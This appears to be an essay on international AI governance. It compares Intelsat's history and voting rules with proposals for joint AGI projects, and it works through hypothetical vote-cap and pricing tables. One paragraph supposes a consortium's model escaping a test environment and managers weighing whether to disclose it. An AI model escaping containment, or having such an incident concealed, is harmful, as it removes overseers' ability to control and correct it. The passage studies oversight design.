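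Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter in which the institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Yet the government will seek the international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Britain could spend a year negotiating and still have no law that applied to Google DeepMind's work in London.

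Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. If an American forum and a Chinese organisation each wrote standards for their own members, a developer could comply with one and ignore the other, and neither body could inspect the other country's leading companies.

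After Trump and Xi met in September, the American government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or negotiations with China on reducing risk, and that China has a similar problem. This would also hinder a global agency, which needs one authority in each country to receive its requests and make companies obey them. Sharing information about accidents is a more modest task, which the two governments could begin without agreeing on inspections.

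The American government remains the main obstacle to such an agency. Its reviews of models before release are voluntary, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework for them. Other countries therefore cannot check what the reviews cover or adopt them as a common standard. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without American consent, an agency could still set standards, test models that companies chose to submit and advise other governments on which ones to keep out, but it could not inspect most of the laboratories that train frontier models.

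## Joint public-private development: the Intelsat model and its AI versions

A global agency would ask the United States to let outsiders inspect its companies but could offer little in return. In a joint project, the partners would build advanced AI together, so each would own part of the result and have a say over the risks. The main precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States proposed Intelsat and at first controlled it, and private companies signed one of its founding agreements in their own names.

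### How Intelsat began

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it planned a worldwide satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the government wanted something else. AT&T was developing medium-orbit satellites, which needed a large fleet and expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. But President Kennedy wanted to win those countries over in the Cold War and to have a quick success in the space race.

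Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, the Justice Department feared a monopoly, and the Defense Department thought private ownership would be faster. Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created Comsat, a private company with a public mandate. Communications carriers such as AT&T bought half of its shares and had six of the 15 board seats. The general public bought the other half and also had six seats, and the president appointed the remaining three directors.

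On 20 August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and its minimum after new members joined at 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have reduced 60.1% to 49.9%. Other histories usually give an initial share of 61%, which would fall to 50.6%. With either initial share, the United States could block any decision.

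The American member could not make the most important decisions alone, however. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the American votes plus 8.5% were enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

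### One agreement for states and another for operators

The Europeans had accepted American control on condition that all parties would renegotiate later. Those negotiations produced a permanent treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). It opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973.

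Governments signed the treaty. Each government then either signed a second document, the Operating Agreement, or chose a telecommunications operator, "public or private", to sign it. The United States chose Comsat. The Operating Agreement contained the commercial duties, such as paying a share of the capital, and its signatories owed these duties themselves. National law still governed the relationship between an operator and its own government. Comsat was therefore bound by both the international agreement it had signed and the American statute that had created it.

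Each operator's share of the investment matched its share of the system's use, so a company that carried 5% of the traffic put up 5% of the capital and earned a return on it. All users, including those that had not invested, paid the same rate for the same service.

Intelsat had three governing bodies. The Assembly of Parties gave each state one vote and dealt with general policy and long-term aims. The Meeting of Signatories did the same for the operators. The treaty gives every signatory one vote there, although Forethought's summary describes these votes as weighted. Only the Board of Governors, which ran the system, used weighted votes.

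No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. If the board could not agree unanimously, a major decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The first route alone would have given a governor with 40% a veto, because the others had only 60%. The second route limited that veto. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the largest investor, Comsat, which therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

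Comsat also lost its role as permanent manager. It kept a management contract for six years, and then Intelsat's own director general took over. Intelsat bought its satellites through open international tenders and chose the bids with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time.

### Private competitors and privatisation

The treaty aimed at a single global system but did not ban competitors. A member had to consult the Assembly before it, or anyone under its jurisdiction, set up a separate international system. The Assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make a recommendation. For a domestic system, the member had to consult the board, but only about technical compatibility.

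The monopoly weakened gradually. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s and regional systems in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international systems were in the American national interest, although the government at first kept them out of ordinary telephone traffic, Intelsat's main business. PanAmSat, a private American company, launched its first satellite in 1988. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

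Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries and, because it had to charge everyone the same, in poor ones too. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support it. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, and Intelsat did so in July 2001. A small intergovernmental organisation still checks that the company serves countries that depend on it. Intelsat's monopoly lasted only while its most powerful member, the United States, wanted it, and the duty to consult did little to protect it afterwards.

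### The case for an Intelsat for AI

Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work. AGI would probably be more a commercial technology than a military or scientific one, though many writers compare an AGI project to the Manhattan Project or CERN. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat as evidence that countries can jointly build something of great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have launched the satellites alone, but it chose partners because it wanted other countries to accept the system.

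They also see a practical lesson in how quickly Intelsat began. The interim agreements came only two years after the American statute. The United States negotiated with a small group of allies, kept the United Nations out of the talks, and left the hardest questions for later. An AI project could similarly start with temporary terms that favour Washington and a promise to renegotiate them. This assumes that the Americans expect their lead to shrink, as they did in the 1960s, because a government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make that promise.

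Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have far more important military uses, which would make the United States reluctant to share it. It suggests starting with close intelligence partners, such as Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and giving later members more limited access. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because Taiwanese and Dutch companies are essential to the chip industry. That gives the allies more bargaining power, though it could also slow negotiations.

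The largest difference is probably the position of private companies. Comsat entered an almost empty market, and the US government controlled every rocket that could launch its satellites. An AI project would have to deal with companies that already own the best models, most of the chips and a large customer base. Intelsat shows that governments and companies can share control of a new network, but it is a much less useful guide to taking over an existing industry.

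MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a promising design for an international AGI project if there is to be one, but they do not claim that such a project is desirable. MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) sets out a fuller plan, though he describes the note as work in progress that he does not expect to continue. The version on Forethought's site, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

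### Three governments, two companies and a cap

Suppose three governments and two companies, X and Y, invest in such a project, and both companies are based in country A. Intelsat had only one signatory per country, so giving companies seats beside their own government changes the model. The board keeps Intelsat's 40% cap, but the other rules need adjusting because "all the governors except three" would let any two of the five members decide. Here a major decision needs either three members with two-thirds of the votes or any four members.

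| Hypothetical member | Investment share (%) | Votes after the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | 52 | 40 |
| Company X | 18 | 21 |
| Company Y | 12 | 15 |
| Government B | 10 | 13 |
| Government C | 8 | 11 |

Government A is 12 points over the cap, so the other two governments and the two companies gain three points each. Suppose the three governments want to delay a risky training run and both companies object. The governments have 64% of the votes, just short of the two-thirds they need, so the delay fails. Without the cap, they would have had 70% and won. The cap was meant to restrain the largest government, but it also moved six points from the governments to the companies.

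It does not restrain country A very well either. Government A and its two companies together have 76%, so they can approve the training run even if B and C both vote against it. The other four members can overrule government A, but only if they all agree.

The members could fix both problems by applying the cap to countries. Government A and its companies would then share 40% of the votes, and redistributing the excess 42 points would give B 31% and C 29%. If country A's members had to vote together, every major decision would need support from them and one other government. But if government A decided how they voted, the companies would provide 30% of the money without having an independent vote, and they might want a higher return or guaranteed access to the models in exchange.

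### Three other designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and two papers from 2023 describe joint projects. These projects differ from Intelsat and from each other mainly in what they leave for outside developers to do.

| | Allied Public-Private Partnership | Multinational AGI Consortium | Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The United States, its allies and companies, with Washington making the final decisions | A treaty organisation of member states | An international public-private partnership |
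| Funder | Governments, technology companies and large investors | Member states; the proposal has no detailed budget | Member states and development programmes |
| Access to results | Members, through a central service or licensed national operators | All members share the benefits, but few people see the most advanced research | Countries that the market serves badly, at affordable prices |
| Outside developers | They get the newest chips last and may eventually join | They may not train models above a computing threshold | They stay in business and can become suppliers |

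Belfield proposes his partnership in response to the rising cost of training. He expects a single frontier training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers needed for it to cost about ten times as much. The partners would begin with a pilot project in the United States, under American security, and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help to fund. That programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

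Belfield rejects voting because it could lead to deadlock or let the others outvote the US government. Allies and companies could instead raise objections, and leave if the US government ignored them. The threat of leaving would give them some influence, since each new stage would need more money and chips. A country that contributed only money would have less influence than the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies are much harder to replace.

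He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. The peacefulness ranking is the most doubtful, because the partnership would keep China from buying the best chips, and he accepts that adversaries could feel threatened. He proposes reassuring them by sharing edited risk assessments and some details of planned training runs.

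*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter monopoly. The consortium would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would make cloud companies block any other training run above about 10²⁴ operations, the same low threshold as in Trager and colleagues' example, and would refuse to export AI chips to non-members. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

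The consortium would first try to make models about as capable as GPT-4 provably safe, and would build stronger ones only if it succeeded. GPT-4 was close to the frontier in 2023, but now the plan would ban every leading developer from training new models while the consortium worked on a much weaker one. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it, and these are the hardest parts of the plan.

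The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose has a much more modest aim. It would resemble Gavi, which helps poor countries obtain vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts and sometimes promises to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The Collaborative could similarly pay a frontier developer to build a model that works well in languages with few paying customers, or buy access to an existing model and resell that access cheaply.

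Unlike a vaccine, a general-purpose model might give the people it helps the means to harm others. Ho and colleagues would therefore exclude states likely to use the technology for violence, or make members accept safety rules first. They also doubt that access alone would help the poorest countries much, because people need electricity, internet connections and training to use AI. The Collaborative could still be a useful buyer, but it would have little control over what its suppliers build for other customers.

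### A body that builds AI and polices others

A body that develops advanced AI would understand the dangers better than most regulators, since its staff would see them first. It would also have reasons to excuse its own mistakes. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the consortium proposal, would make the consortium responsible for preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The consortium would then be the only lawful developer and would help stop anyone who might compete with it.

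The United States tried a similar combination with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began work in 1947, developed reactors, promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it played down risks that could slow the industry's growth, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation and development to separate agencies. Engineers at the private companies it regulated could at least dispute its findings. If the consortium were the only advanced developer, few outsiders would have recent experience with the models they needed to assess.

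If one of the consortium's models escaped from a test environment, the managers would have to decide whether to stop a project they had spent years on, and whether to tell the member states. Hausenloy and colleagues say the consortium would stop building if it could not prove a model safe, but do not specify who would judge the proof. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Those rules would protect dangerous knowledge, but they would also discourage the people most likely to report a cover-up from doing so.

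Intelsat had a milder version of this conflict, because the operators on its board advised on whether a competing system would harm their own business. The damage was limited because states made the final recommendation, which was not binding. If an AI project could forbid a competitor to train a model, someone with no stake in the project should make that decision.

Belfield separates the two jobs more clearly. His proposed international inspection agency could oversee both the partnership and the national operators that receive its models. He also recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts, because secrecy can hide errors. During the Cold War, for example, mistaken American fears of a "missile gap" encouraged an arms race. But the US government would make the partnership's main decisions and also be the most powerful member of any agency that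 inspected it. Outside inspectors would therefore need the right to publish at least a summary of their findings without the partnership's consent.

Hausenloy and colleagues also allow for a separate auditing body. It could test the consortium's models, run its own research group to keep its skills current, and have the power to suspend a training run. This body would add costs and let more people see the models, but without it, the consortium would be the only judge of its own work.

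### What a lawful monopoly does to racing, prices and innovation

A legislature or treaty can create a monopoly that competing companies could not lawfully form themselves. The main safety argument for such a monopoly is that a sole developer has no domestic competitor to beat, so it can take the time to fix a fault.

Developers could race harder before the monopoly begins. If each company's stake depended on the value of its models, developers would rush to train larger ones before the valuation. Setting the valuation date in the past would remove most of that incentive. A foreign rival is harder to deal with. Intersputnik never threatened Intelsat, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, but China has strong reasons to want its own frontier AI. The consortium would avoid a race with China by including it, if both powers agreed to join. Belfield instead relies on the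 allies having a large enough lead to take their time, which works only while the chip restrictions are effective.

Monopolies also tend to overcharge, but Intelsat's ownership rule reduced its members' incentive to do so. Suppose an AI project raises its prices and collects an extra $10 billion a year, with no change in use.

| Hypothetical member | Share of use | Share of ownership | Extra cost | Extra profit | Net effect |
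|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style member | 10% | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Country that uses much but owns little | 10% | 2% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Company that owns much but uses little | 5% | 18% | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | +$1.3 billion |

When ownership matches use, a member gains nothing from a higher price, because it pays as a customer whatever it earns as an owner. If ownership depends on who contributed the most capital or the best models, a higher price benefits the large investors at the expense of the large users. An AI project could copy Intelsat and adjust its members' shares each year to match use, although companies would resist losing part of their stake. The rule also does not protect the final customer, because a national operator could pass a higher price on to the public and keep the dividend. Intelsat's prices fell when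 competitors arrived, so its ownership rule had evidently not kept them as low as possible.

Joint development could help or hinder innovation. A single developer can choose a technology that the market would neglect. Intelsat adopted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poor countries because the ground stations were simpler, and Forethought thinks an AI project could similarly favour safer designs. But the developer might choose wrongly, and there would be no competitor to reveal the mistake. Belfield warns that his partnership would be more bureaucratic and could encourage one approach to training. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to a single site.

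An AI project could preserve some competition over ideas by inviting tenders, as Intelsat did. The project could own the computers and control when large models are trained, while several developers compete for contracts to design the models. It could also pay two teams to build safeguards independently and have each attack the other's. However, a team with an unpopular idea would still have only one possible customer.

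### Buying out, squeezing or inviting the companies

Belfield thinks that nationalising the existing developers at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them for less would face strong legal and political opposition. The American constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. A law that only banned certain training runs might not count as a taking, because the companies would keep their buildings, chips and existing models, but they would certainly argue in court that it did.

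Even a government willing to pay would have to decide what a company was worth. Suppose investors value a developer at $600 billion, and the value falls to $150 billion when the government announces its monopoly. Paying the lower price would make the owners bear the cost of the policy. Paying the higher price would compensate them for profits the company might never have earned, including some that depended on taking risks the project was supposed to prevent. When American courts set compensation for land, they usually ignore changes in value caused by the public project, and that rule would favour the owners here.

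Congress used a cheaper method with Comsat, letting the carriers buy half of the new company. As a result, AT&T became its largest shareholder, although the government had wanted to prevent an AT&T monopoly. AI developers could likewise exchange their frontier research teams and computers for shares in the joint project and keep their other products. A company would accept if it expected to earn more from its shares than from staying outside.

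Belfield proposes making it less attractive to stay outside the partnership. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and might later sell them only to the partnership for a set period. Private developers could still train smaller models, build products on the partnership's models and buy its older chips. They could legally compete at the frontier, but would soon be unable to without new chips. He calls this a major intervention in the market, which might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. It would probably face fewer legal obstacles than a seizure, but joining would hardly be voluntary. A smaller developer with few chips in stock would have to accept the partnership's terms long before Google did.

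*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* avoids the problem by leaving development with one or more existing companies. It would encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them, strengthen the companies' internal governance, and reduce the risk that a government seizes them. The government would still set rules for responsible development. The paper presents this model as more practical than an Intelsat, a CERN or a Manhattan Project, especially if AGI arrives soon, because nobody has to build a new institution or value a whole industry first.

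Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits but not necessarily any control. Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, so a pension fund in Kenya or Brazil could own 5% of a developer and have almost no influence over its release decisions. Poor countries could afford fewer shares, and would benefit less unless someone gave them shares. Several companies would also continue to race, so the government's rules would have to restrain them, whereas the other designs rely on a monopoly to prevent a race.
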